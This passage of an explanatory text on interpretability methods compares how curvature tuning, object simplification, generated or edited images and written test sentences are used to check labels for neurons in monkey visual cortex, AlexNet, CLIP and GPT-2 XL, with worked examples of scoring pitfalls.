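Here cⱼ and aⱼ are the curvature and position of piece j, μ_c and μ_a are the cell's preferred values, σ_c and σ_a set how quickly the response falls away from those values, and k is a scaling constant. An invented cell with μ_c = 1, σ_c = 0.4, μ_a = 135°, σ_a = 23° and k = 1 responds most to a sharp point at the upper left, which gives a response of 1. A blunter point in the same place, with a curvature of 0.6, gives 0.61, and a sharp point 46° away gives 0.14. A shape with both of these points and no better match gives 0.61, because the response depends only on the best-matching piece.

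The median correlation between the model's predictions and the cells' responses was 0.46, which means the model accounts for about a fifth of the variation in a typical cell's responses. Adding the curvature of the two neighbouring pieces raised the correlation to 0.57, or about a third of the variation. Some of the rest is noise, and some probably comes from properties of the shapes that the model ignores. Pasupathy and Connor also chose cells that seemed sensitive to complex shapes and often skipped those that seemed to respond only to a bar's orientation, so their results can't show how common this tuning is in V4.

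Even in a set of drawn shapes, properties can be correlated. Most of the curves pointed outwards from the centre, so a point at the top right also pointed towards the top right, and a cell could have preferred either the position or the direction. To separate the two, the experimenters drew teardrops whose tips varied in direction and were also shifted sideways. Of 29 cells tested, 23 preferred tips in roughly the same place relative to the shape's centre, even when the direction changed. This supports position as the relevant property, though the original 366 shapes alone would have left the question open.

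### Starting from an object and simplifying it

Both studies started with simple stimuli, but a researcher can also start with a complicated object and simplify it. *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) describes how Tanaka's group did this with cells in area TE, near the end of the visual pathway in monkeys. They first recorded a cell's responses to many three-dimensional models of animals and plants. They then put an image of the most effective object on a screen and simplified it step by step, keeping a simplification only if the cell still responded maximally. The smallest combination of features that still produced the maximal response was the cell's "critical feature". For one cell, they reduced the image of a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a short projection below it.

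The group then edited the simplified image to check which parts mattered. One cell responded best to a model of a pear, which they simplified to a rounded body and a rounded head at the upper left, joined by a smooth, concave neck.

| Change to the reduced pear | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Show the head or the body alone | No response |
| Replace the round head with a square | Response disappears |
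| Cut the body in half | Falls by 51 percent |
| Straighten the neck or give it sharp corners | Falls by 78 or 85 percent |
| Change the length or width of the projection | Little effect |

These targeted edits show that the head and body excite the cell together, but neither does alone. An experimenter who tested the parts separately, starting with circles, might never have found the combination. An earlier group had tried to build outlines from simple mathematical components and found that a TE cell's response to a composite outline was far from the sum of its responses to the components.

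However, the critical feature may depend on the order of the simplifications. Suppose that a cell responds fully to either a red patch or a round outline, and its best object is an apple. If the experimenter removes the colour first, the cell keeps firing and the round outline is identified as critical. Removing the outline first would identify red instead. The result also depends on the initial collection of objects, since the cell may respond much more strongly to something outside the few dozen models it was shown. Tanaka (2003), in *Columns for Complex Visual Object Features in the Inferotemporal Cortex*, acknowledges that the method has limitations.

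### The V4 shapes in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, gave AlexNet the same test as the V4 cells. AlexNet is an artificial network from 2012 that classifies images. It has five convolutional layers (Conv1 to Conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (FC6 to FC8), whose units each receive input from the whole previous layer. Most of the network's 1.5 million units are copies of one another at different positions, which left 22,096 distinct units to study.

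The stimuli were 362 white-on-black images of 51 shapes, each drawn at up to eight rotations. The shapes were at most 32 pixels across, small enough to move around within the receptive fields of every layer except Conv1. Although AlexNet had been trained only on photographs, the shapes activated its convolutional layers about as strongly as photographs did. From FC6 onwards, the shapes produced only a third to a half of the range of activations that an equal number of photographs did. Thirteen percent of units gave zero for every shape, and another 7 percent responded to only one. The researchers excluded units that were either more or less selective than the V4 cells.

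They then fitted the curvature model to each remaining unit. For most layers, the median correlation was somewhat higher than in V4, but AlexNet's activations have no noise. Correcting for noise in the V4 recordings raised the V4 median above that of every layer. Correlations were lower in an untrained copy of AlexNet with random weights, where only 14 percent of units exceeded 0.5 and none reached the highest values found in the trained network.

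A good fit at one position could still be misleading, so the researchers moved the shapes across each receptive field. A unit that really detects a curve in a certain part of an object should prefer the same shapes wherever the object appears. They measured this with a translation invariance score:

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

Each p is the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at one position, and the sums run over all pairs of different positions. A score of 1 means the pattern of preferences is the same everywhere, apart from its overall strength, and 0 means the patterns are uncorrelated. The score gives little weight to positions where the unit hardly responds. For example, suppose responses have standard deviations of 4, 4 and 0.5 at three positions, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first two and zero correlation between each of those and the third. The average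 of the three correlations is 0.3, but the score is 14.4 / 20 = 0.72.

When the shapes were in the centre, the responses of unit 113 in Conv2 had a correlation of 0.78 with the model, and the shapes that produced the strongest responses all had a sharp point at the upper left. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87 percent of its maximum, but its responses to the individual shapes had almost no correlation with those at the centre. It was now responding strongly to a different set of shapes, so "sharp point at the upper left of an object" was a poor label.

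Invariance increased with depth. Only Conv5 and the three fully connected layers had median scores close to or above those of 39 V4 cells from another study. The best unit overall, number 3591 in FC7, had a correlation of 0.77 and an invariance score of 0.91. The hypothetical ideal V4 cell used for comparison had scores of 0.80 and 0.97, but these come from different cells in different studies, so no real cell is known to have both.

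### Which photographs activate the same units

Pospisil and colleagues tested whether the curvature labels also fitted photographs. They took the ten most V4-like units in each layer from Conv2 to FC8 and searched 50,000 photographs for the ones that activated each unit most and least. They also projected each unit's activation back onto the photograph to see which parts had contributed.

In Conv2, the curvature labels mostly failed. Unit 113 responded most to lines at one orientation, including lines within textures, and least to textures roughly perpendicular to them. This explains its responses to the drawings, since the shapes it responded to strongly had long edges leading to a point at the upper left.

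The labels did better in the middle layers. One Conv3 unit responded to the rounded lower borders of light objects, particularly dogs' paws, and a Conv5 unit responded to upward points such as wolves' ears and church steeples. Other units responded most to whole circles, and one of these responded especially strongly to vehicle wheels. These photographs are consistent with the units responding to certain outlines, but they don't show that the units respond only to outline. A unit that responded most to pale fur along a rounded border would also respond to paws.

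Labels based on drawn stimuli can be checked in AlexNet's last layer, because each unit there is known to represent one of the 1,000 categories the network was trained to recognize. The unit for red wolves had a correlation of 0.73 with the curvature model and an invariance score of 0.91. Those two measures suggest that it detects upward-facing concavities, roughly the shape between two pointed ears. That label is partly right, but it leaves out everything else about a red wolf.

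The drawn shapes seem to lack much of what the deeper units respond to. For the ten units in the last layer, the best photograph produced on average more than eight times the activation of the best drawn shape. The ratio was four to five in FC6 and FC7 and about two in Conv2 to Conv4. The comparison favours the photographs, because there were 50,000 of them and only 362 shapes, but these numbers were the same for every layer, so they are unlikely to explain the increase with depth. Pospisil and colleagues suspect that the deeper units combine outline with other properties, such as texture and colour.

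In the published reviews of Pospisil and colleagues' study, reviewers objected that the result was unsurprising because both AlexNet and the visual system had adapted to natural images, and because a convolutional network is designed to tolerate changes in position. The authors replied that their monkeys had grown up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's categories, while AlexNet had never seen the test shapes. Their answer about position was better. The untrained network had the same design but scored far lower, so the design alone could not explain the result.

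The reviewers also asked which stimuli to use and how to validate models. The researchers pointed to units whose preferences among shapes matched their preferences among photographs, but conceded that only a minority passed every check. The comparison with photographs was also qualitative. The researchers expected to find boundaries, and they themselves judged whether boundaries mattered in the images. Cammarata had labelled images for 3b:379 without knowing the activations, but nobody did this for these photographs.

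### Frequency changes and the missing orientations

Drawn stimuli can also test properties that have no obvious outline. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1's layer 3a that seem to respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurry area on the other. In photographs, this pattern often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's feathers against distant leaves. The neurons also responded to the text of a watermark, where the amount of detail changes without any boundary between objects, so the label "object boundary" would not fully describe them.

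The researchers drew images with a fine pattern (high frequency) on one side and a coarse pattern (low frequency) on the other, then varied the orientation of the division and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full circle. This agrees with the label, but varying these two properties can't rule out that the neurons respond to some other difference between the two sides, such as colour.

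They also tested how the network builds these neurons. An analysis of the weights suggested that each one combines the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for high frequencies and one for low, in a different spatial arrangement. To test this, the researchers drew images with a single frequency and measured two weighted combinations of neurons. As predicted, one combination responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and both mostly ignored orientation. The drawn texture consisted of two sets of waves at right angles and looked slightly different when rotated, so a small effect of orientation could have come from the drawings.

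Gorton found her features for the missing orientations by repeating the test with drawn curves. She trained an SAE on the part of layer 3b that contains most of the curve neurons, then tested its features on curves with the same range of orientations and radii that the original team had used. Some features filled the gaps, and others closely matched known neurons. Because the stimuli were the same, the new responses can't come from a change in the drawings. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples, so it shows that such features exist but not how completely they cover the range of orientations.

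The plots for neurons and features give activations in standard deviations, which makes their heights hard to compare. If a unit outputs 1 on 10 percent of photographs and 0 on the rest, an activation of 1 is 3 standard deviations above its mean. If it outputs 1 on only 0.1 percent, the same activation is about 32 standard deviations above its mean. SAE features usually activate rarely, so a feature may look far more responsive than a neuron for this reason alone. The scale doesn't affect the preferred orientation, which is what matters for filling the gaps.

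Gorton also examined one of the layer's double curve detectors. The SAE split it mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both curves. When she trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and that of the single-curve features rose. This suggests the double feature was at least partly a product of the SAE's settings. A tuning curve can accurately describe a feature without showing that the network contains a separate unit of that kind.

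### Artificial or natural inputs

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how far to trust tests that use artificial stimuli. In 2005, Rust and Movshon argued for artificial stimuli, and Felsen and Dan argued for natural ones. These experiments show the strengths and weaknesses of both kinds of stimuli.

Artificial stimuli let researchers vary one property while holding the others constant, which photographs rarely allow. Hubel and Wiesel could rotate a slit without changing the amount of light, and Pasupathy and Connor could draw new teardrops when position and direction turned out to vary together in their first set.

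The case for natural stimuli is that a unit can respond to a combination of features that have little effect alone, and researchers can't draw a combination they haven't thought of. Two examples are Tanaka's pear cell and the cup-rim neuron in InceptionV1, which looked like a curve detector when tested with drawn curves. Natural inputs also show which of a unit's possible responses occur in ordinary use.

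With a trained network, a further concern is that a white shape on a black background may be unlike anything in the training data. If a deep unit doesn't respond to a drawn wolf's ear, it may not respond to pointed outlines at all, or it may respond to them only when there is fur. A strong response is easier to interpret because it shows that the drawing is sufficient to activate the unit, but the unit may still rely on something else in photographs. SAE features add another source of error. Gorton's SAE learned to reconstruct activations from photographs, and it may reconstruct those from drawings less well. Measuring its reconstruction error on the drawn curves would show how serious this is.

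Researchers also have less need to choose between natural and artificial inputs when they study networks. Testing a V4 cell with 366 shapes, five times each, took at least 23 minutes, and the animal had to keep its eyes still during every trial. A network gives the same response to an input every time and can process both the drawings and 50,000 photographs, so there is little reason to test a unit with only one of them.

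Experiments between the two may be more useful. Tanaka's group started with an object and moved towards a simple shape. An experimenter could also do the reverse, starting with the outline of a wolf's ear and adding fur, shading and then a background. If the activation of AlexNet's red-wolf unit jumped when the fur was added, the experimenter could put the same fur on a rounded outline to test whether the unit responds to it without the ear.

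## Generated and edited images

A short program can draw a curve from an orientation and a radius, but no simple formula can produce a wolf's fur, a church steeple or a snowy field. To test a unit that seems to respond to one of these, researchers can generate pictures of it with a text-to-image model or edit the relevant part of an existing photograph. Both methods give researchers less control than drawing does, because they no longer set every pixel themselves.

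### From a label to a score

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned image generation into a routine test of labels. The test starts with a unit of an image network and a label that some other method has proposed for it, and has three steps:

1. **Generate pictures of the label.** CoSy inserts the label into a prompt, by default "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label, and a text-to-image model makes 50 pictures.
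2. **Record activations.** The network processes these pictures and a control set of natural photographs covering many classes. If the unit has an activation at every position in the image, CoSy averages them.
3. **Compare the two sets.** CoSy calculates two scores.

One score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. CoSy's formula counts ties as zero instead of half, so a unit that is silent on every image would score 0, not 0.5. The other score is the mean activation difference (MAD):

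MAD = (M₁ − M₀) / s₀

M₁ is the mean activation on the generated pictures, and M₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation on the controls. MAD uses only the controls' standard deviation, so it is the average z-score of the generated pictures relative to the controls. Cohen's d would pool the standard deviations of both sets.

The MAD can be very high when the area is not. Suppose the snow unit's activations on the controls have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Its activation is 10 on half of the generated pictures, which is above every control, and 0.2 on the other half, which is above only 40 percent of the controls. The mean on the generated pictures is 5.1, so the MAD is (5.1 − 0.4) / 0.8 ≈ 5.9, but the area is only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A result like this suggests that the label is too broad, or that the generator drew what it describes properly only half the time.

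### Do the pictures show the concept?

Kopf and colleagues first checked how closely generated images resembled real ones. They took 50 ImageNet classes, tried five prompts with two generators, and measured similarity with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space where related ones lie close together. The default prompt had the highest average similarity, 0.72. Three plainer prompts scored 0.70 or 0.71 with the same generator, while "a painting of" scored 0.64. For Places365 scenes, "photo of" scored slightly higher than a prompt asking for a close-up.

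The next check used output units, whose correct labels are known. In four classifiers, including InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), generated pictures of a class activated its unit slightly more than real photographs did, though the activations overlapped heavily. The correct labels had average areas of 0.98 or 0.99 and average MADs between 6.5 and 13.1. Labels of randomly chosen classes had areas between 0.44 and 0.49 and MADs near zero.

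The random labels also test for a confound. CoSy compares generated close-ups with ordinary photographs, so a unit that responds to blurred backgrounds, or to the glossy look of many generated pictures, could score well with any label. The pictures for the random labels came from the same generator and prompt but did not raise the output units' activations, which suggests that the confound is not a problem for those units. However, training pushes output units to respond to one class and ignore everything else, and a unit in a middle layer may well respond to blur. For such a unit, generated pictures of other concepts would be a better-matched control than photographs.

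Kopf and colleagues then used CoSy to compare labelling methods on 50 random units from a late layer of each of six networks. INVERT, which chooses from a dataset's labels, and CLIP-Dissect, which also considers 20,000 common English words, had average areas between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, had averages between 0.44 and 0.65. INVERT may have had an advantage because it selects labels by the same area measure, although it computes that measure on photographs.

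MILAN's low scores are hard to interpret. Its labels included "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which text-to-image models struggle to render, so a low score could mean that the label was wrong or that the generated images didn't show what it described. Kopf and colleagues reply that the difficulty partly reflects the quality of the labels, since people should be able to understand a good one. That is a fair criticism of "nothing", but "white areas" is clear, and a few lines of code could draw them.

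Scores also tended to be lower in the earlier layers of the network ResNet18. Feature visualizations suggested that units there respond to simple patterns, while the labelling methods mostly named more complicated things. Drawn stimuli are probably still the better test for these units.

### Discarding labels that fail

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, used generated images to score labels and remove bad ones. They kept only units whose 99th-percentile activation was more than ten times the median, reasoning that other units may have no clear preference. For each remaining unit, they cropped the 20 top-activating images to the most active region and grouped the crops by similarity. They then used CLIP to choose two candidate labels for each group, so a unit could have several labels.

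To test a label, they generated pictures of what it describes and measured the activation rate, which is the share of those pictures that raise the unit's activation above a threshold T. Only the top 1 percent of natural images produce activations above T. The activation rate resembles the sensitivity defined earlier, with a strict criterion for counting the unit as active.

One unit in ResNet18 received two labels based on its top-activating images, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Images generated from the labels had activation rates of 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beards, and Ji and colleagues concluded that the second label may be wrong. The top-activating images alone could not have separated the two labels. Random natural images would have a rate of 0.01, so the rate for beards was still 26 times chance. Perhaps the unit responds weakly to beards, or the generator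 put some of them on curly-haired dogs.

Ji and colleagues discard every label whose rate is below the average for all labels, then average the rest. On the network ResNet50 the final average was 86.3 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this lead comes simply from dropping the low rates. If four labels have rates of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the average is 0.65, and discarding the lower two raises it to 0.9 without improving any label. Without the verification step, their method averaged 72.9 percent, a fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's and still clearly higher.

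A cut-off at the average also discards some labels when all of them are good and keeps some when all of them are bad. A fixed cut-off would avoid this. Testing the remaining labels on a second batch of pictures would show whether their rates stay high.

The test also depends on which images the generator can produce. When Ji and colleagues applied their method to a network trained on satellite images, the average rate was 75.5 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for a network trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images differed visibly from the aerial ones in perspective and texture. A correct label such as "river" could fail the test because the generator shows rivers from the bank.

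### Written hypotheses for monkey neurons

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used generated images to test descriptions of 438 neurons in V1 (the striate cortex) and 205 in V4 of macaque monkeys. They ran the images through a "digital twin" instead of showing them to monkeys. The twin is an artificial network trained on earlier recordings of these neurons to predict each neuron's response to any image.

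The team ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and found the 15 with the highest predicted response for each neuron. For neurons with enough baseline activity to show suppression, they also took the 15 with the lowest. A language model wrote a detailed caption for each of these photographs. It then used only the captions to write a hypothesis about what excites or suppresses the neuron. For a neuron that seemed to respond most strongly to eyes, the hypothesis described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature.

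For each hypothesis, the language model then wrote 15 prompts that kept the supposed feature but varied the surrounding objects, materials and scenes. This is better than repeating one prompt 50 times, because a background that changes between images can't easily explain a consistent response. After generating the images, the team tried many rotations, small shifts and small changes of scale on each one, and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. They applied the same search to random photographs as a control.

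| Area and predicted response | Neurons reaching it with hypothesis images | Neurons reaching it with random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The percentiles refer to the predicted responses to the ImageNet photographs. Lad and colleagues count a neuron as a success if its best generated image passes the threshold. This criterion is lenient with 15 images, because the best of 15 unaltered random photographs would exceed the 95th percentile for 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent, of neurons. The control figure of 8.8 percent must therefore have been calculated from the random images in some other way, and the gap in the table probably exaggerates the contribution of the hypotheses. The hypotheses still seem informative,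 because 84.4 percent of V4 neurons had a generated image above the 99th percentile, while the best of 15 random photographs would reach that level for only 14 percent.

The search also limits what the test can show about V1. It included every rotation because the image generator couldn't reliably draw an edge at the right angle. A hypothesis that named the wrong orientation could therefore pass, even though Hubel and Wiesel found that orientation matters most for many of these cells.

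Relying on the twin is the larger problem. For V4, it consists of an image classifier with fixed weights and, for each neuron, a weighted sum of the classifier's features. The test therefore directly measures combinations of artificial units that predict the neurons' responses. Lad and colleagues included only neurons that the twin predicted reasonably well, which left 52 percent of those recorded in V4 and 84 percent in V1. They also warn that the captioning model, the image generator and the twin were all trained on images like those in ImageNet, so the three may give consistent results based on features that matter less to the monkey. They call recordings from real neurons an essential next step.

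### Simplifying and covering a photograph

Editing a photograph leaves most of it unchanged, so the original can serve as the control. A generated image differs from its control in many ways.

One kind of edit removes every part of an image that the response doesn't need. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed segments from photographs one at a time until each photograph contained roughly the minimum that a scene classifier needed to recognize the scene. They first used regions found by segmenting the image, then object outlines from a labelled database. The results suggested that the classifier relied heavily on detecting objects.

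This is close to how Tanaka's group reduced a water bottle to an ellipse, except that the criterion here was the classifier's answer instead of one unit's activation. An experimenter studying a unit could repeatedly remove whichever segment lowers its activation least, and stop when the activation falls below, say, 90 percent of its original value. The remaining segments are enough to activate the unit in that photograph, though removing segments in a different order might leave different ones, as it could in Tanaka's experiments.

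Occlusion tests which parts of a photograph a unit's activation depends on. The experimenter covers a small patch, records the activation, and repeats this across the photograph to map how far the activation falls at each position. The map identifies the regions that matter but doesn't show which concept the unit responds to within them. If covering a dog's head reduces the unit's activation to zero, the unit may respond to the ears, the fur or the dark eyes.

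Occlusion can also miss parts that matter. Suppose a photograph shows two similar dogs and the experimenter records the unit's highest activation anywhere in the image. Covering either dog leaves this maximum at 6.0 because the other still activates the unit, so neither appears to matter on the map, even though covering both lowers the maximum to 0.5. Step-by-step simplification would have avoided this mistake by removing one dog and keeping the other.

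A patch that covers part of an image, such as a grey rectangle over a dog in the snow, is itself a new stimulus. A black patch adds a dark shape, and a blurred one may activate a unit that responds to blur. A drop in the unit's activation is more likely to come from what the patch hides if it appears with several kinds of patch.

### Writing words on an image

An experimenter can also add something to a photograph. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied units that respond to a concept in more than one form. The units are in the image network of CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. OpenAI's post about the same work, *multimodal neurons*, describes them as generalizing across the literal and the iconic. Writing a concept's name on an unrelated photograph tests this directly, because it adds the written form without anything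 that looks like the object.

The Decoder reported a test in which adding several dollar signs to a picture of a poodle, without any banknotes or coins, activated a unit associated with finance. CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. A more extreme example in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* repeats the word "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat. CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent.

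The meerkat result shows a change in CLIP's answer but doesn't identify the units responsible. The eight words also cover parts of the animal, which could explain some of the fall in "meerkat", though not the rise in "iPod". To test whether a unit responds to a word's meaning, the experimenter would write an unrelated word of the same length, size and colour in the same places. For the finance unit, percent signs would be a suitable control for dollar signs.

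After studying how added text misleads CLIP, Chelsea Voss recorded its neurons' responses to images of words from a dictionary. Testing so many words can reveal that a supposed finance neuron also responds to words unrelated to money, which an experimenter might miss by testing only a handful of chosen words.

### Removing a concept with an image model

An image-to-image model edits a photograph according to a written instruction. It can remove an object and fill in a plausible background, whereas cutting out a segment leaves a hole. Because the edit is described in words, the model can also change properties that have no outline, such as material. Automated agents can use these models too. But if the model also changes the lighting or a texture elsewhere in the image, the unit's activation may fall for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested.

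Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested both generated concepts and this kind of removal. They represented each concept by a concept activation vector rather than measuring single units. This vector is a direction in a layer's activations that points from assorted other images towards images of the concept. If generated pictures of "striped" were as good as real ones, both sets should give nearly the same direction.

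They compared the directions for 41 concepts, using three image generators and four classifiers. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.54 and 0.59. Similarity varied greatly by concept and generator. It was between 0.16 and 0.31 for "cast iron" and between 0.73 and 0.84 for "steeple". For "cloister", it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 but 0.39 with GPT-Image-1.

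Generated pictures were also less varied than real ones. The average CLIP similarity between pictures of the same concept was 0.74 for real pictures and between 0.86 and 0.91 for generated ones. A test with 50 nearly identical pictures of steeples provides much less evidence about a unit than a test with 50 different ones. If every steeple stands against a blue sky, the test can't distinguish a unit that responds to steeples from one that responds to a dark point on a blue background.

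These results seem less favourable than those from CoSy, where output units responded almost equally to real and generated pictures, but the two are compatible. An output unit can ignore differences in background and style, while the concept vectors combine many channels from earlier layers, including any that respond to those differences. A single unit in one of these layers might respond normally to generated pictures or be badly affected, so a result from an output unit is little guarantee that an earlier unit will respond normally.

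For the removal test, Astolfi and colleagues asked GPT-Image-1 to remove a concept from photographs of a related class while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For golf balls, the concepts included grass, plastic and sphericity. They then measured how much the edit lowered the concept's importance score, an estimate of its contribution to the classifier's answer. The score fell by an average of 0.031 when real pictures defined the concept, but by only about half as much (0.013 to 0.016) when generated pictures did.

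To check that the removals had worked, Astolfi and colleagues used real concept pictures to measure the fall in importance, and compared it with the fall in the classifier's probability for the class. The two were correlated (0.66 on a rank scale), which they treat as evidence that the removals worked. However, an editor that distorted some photographs more than others could produce the same correlation, because a badly distorted golf ball would lower both numbers. Some concepts also can't be removed without changing other features. Making a golf ball no longer round, for example, also changes its outline, shading and shadow.

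### Separating the concept from the side effects

A useful control is to edit an irrelevant area of the same size in the same photograph. Suppose that an image model removes the dog from photographs of dogs in snow, and a unit's mean activation falls from 6.0 to 5.2. The same model then removes a fir tree of similar size from the original photographs, and the activation falls to 5.5. Repainting an area of that size lowers the activation by about 0.5, so only the remaining 0.3 can be attributed to removing the dog. Running the photographs through the model with an instruction to change nothing would show how much of the 0.5 comes from the model's processing alone.

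Inserting the concept elsewhere is a further check, because insertion and removal tend to have different side effects. To remove a dog, the editing model must fill in the snow behind it, while inserting one may add a shadow and footprints. If the activation falls with removal and rises by a similar amount with insertion, side effects are a less likely explanation.

Generated pictures don't always show the intended concept, so someone who hasn't seen the unit's activations can check each one. Suppose a unit doesn't respond to 20 of 50 pictures, an apparent miss rate of 40 percent. If the checker finds that 15 of the 50 don't show the concept, and the unit responded to none of those 15, then it missed only 5 of the 35 that do, or 14 percent.

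## Written sentences as tests of language neuron explanations

A sentence either contains the word "Thursday" or it doesn't, so an experimenter who tests a unit with text doesn't have to worry that a generator drew the concept badly. Deciding which words a label covers is harder, because many labels for language-model units are phrases that another language model wrote, such as "color-related words".

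### How GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write such labels for 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and picked the 20 that activated each neuron most. They gave GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activations, and it described in a short phrase what the neuron responds to.

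To score the explanation, the team gave GPT-4 the phrase, this time without the activations, and had it predict the neuron's activation at each token of an evaluation text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Most neurons are inactive on most random texts, which leaves little to predict, so the team also scored explanations on ten texts per neuron, five top-activating and five random.

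OpenAI's post of the same title reports that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, which OpenAI takes to mean that the explanations account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and the average in layer 10, for example, was 0.147. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. According to the paper's list of contributions, Leo Gao first noticed that the explanations were too broad.

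### Reading an explanation as a set of strings

Huang and colleagues tested the best of these explanations on sentences written for the purpose. They first interpreted each explanation as a set of strings, E. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set includes "2000" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002". The set is infinite because there are endless ways to refer to a year. An experimenter can test only a finite sample, and the choice of sample affects the result.

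The claim under test is that, for every input q in a test set,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in E

Here a(q) is the neuron's activation on q, or the highest activation among its tokens if there are several. Any activation above zero counts.

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and assembled two sets of sentences for each:

- **Sentences from the explanation.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. If the neuron doesn't activate on the phrase, it is a missed case (a Type I error).
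- **Sentences from the neuron.** The team searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fits the explanation. If it doesn't, it is a false activation (a Type II error).

One of the lists that GPT-3.5 judged was for "color-related words". Its 20 strings included "phoenix", "grandchildren" and "opened", and GPT-3.5 accepted only five: "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue".

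The team checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent of them valid, and excluded wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on explanations about spelling, which a simple program can check instead. GPT-3.5 also repeated some words. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", it gave "crucial" twice, so its 20 sentences tested only 19 different words.

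Missed cases lower precision (the share of inputs in E that activate the neuron, or sensitivity), and false activations lower recall (the share of activating inputs that are in E). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a neuron activates on 13 of the 20 sentences written from its explanation, and the test set also contains 13 sentences in which it activates on something else. The explanation's precision is 13/20 = 0.65, its recall is 13/26 = 0.50 and its F1 is about 0.57. If the experimenter adds another 13 such sentences, recall drops to 13/39 = 0.33, although the neuron and the explanation are the same as before. Recall is therefore comparable only between explanations tested with a similar mix of sentences.

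On average, the 300 explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. When the team paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations do contain information about their neurons. But a typical neuron did not activate on about a third of the sentences its explanation covered, even though the 300 explanations were among the top 0.6 percent by GPT-4's own scoring. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

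The correlation between F1 and the GPT-4 score was about −0.1, so a higher score didn't mean a better explanation within this group. However, all 300 GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. An explanation scoring 0.9 could still be better than one scoring 0.2.

Huang and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error, some of which are shortened here:

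| Explanation | Activates as expected | Missed case | False activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery" | a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| four-digit years | "in Cuba in 1959" | "re-entry in 2003" | a sentence about revamping a website |
| the word "most" and comparison | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" | a sentence about palpable hostility |
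| color-related words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" | "she opened her own bakery" |
| reflexive pronouns | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | a sentence about twisting a doorknob |

Some of these missed cases are hard to call borderline. "Thursday" is as much a day of the week as "Wednesday", and "the most talented artist" contains the word given in the explanation.

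### How a wrong explanation can get a perfect score

These explanations could score so highly because of how the scoring texts were chosen. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". A test that samples both years equally gives this explanation a precision of 0.50, because the neuron doesn't activate on "2001".

The GPT-4 score reveals the error only if one of the ten scoring texts contains "2001". The five top-activating texts are there because they contain "2000". If 0.1 percent of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

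1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 percent. It would take 693 random texts to have an even chance of finding one.

This calculation ignores the top-activating texts, and a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than average to mention 2001 too. If 5 percent of such texts do, the chance that any of the ten texts contains "2001" rises to about 23 percent. Even then, the wrong explanation would most likely get a perfect score. With a less closely related pair of concepts, the chance would fall back towards 0.5 percent.

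Correlation also tolerates some error on the scoring texts themselves. If activations were simply on or off, and rare, the correlation would be approximately

√(precision × recall)

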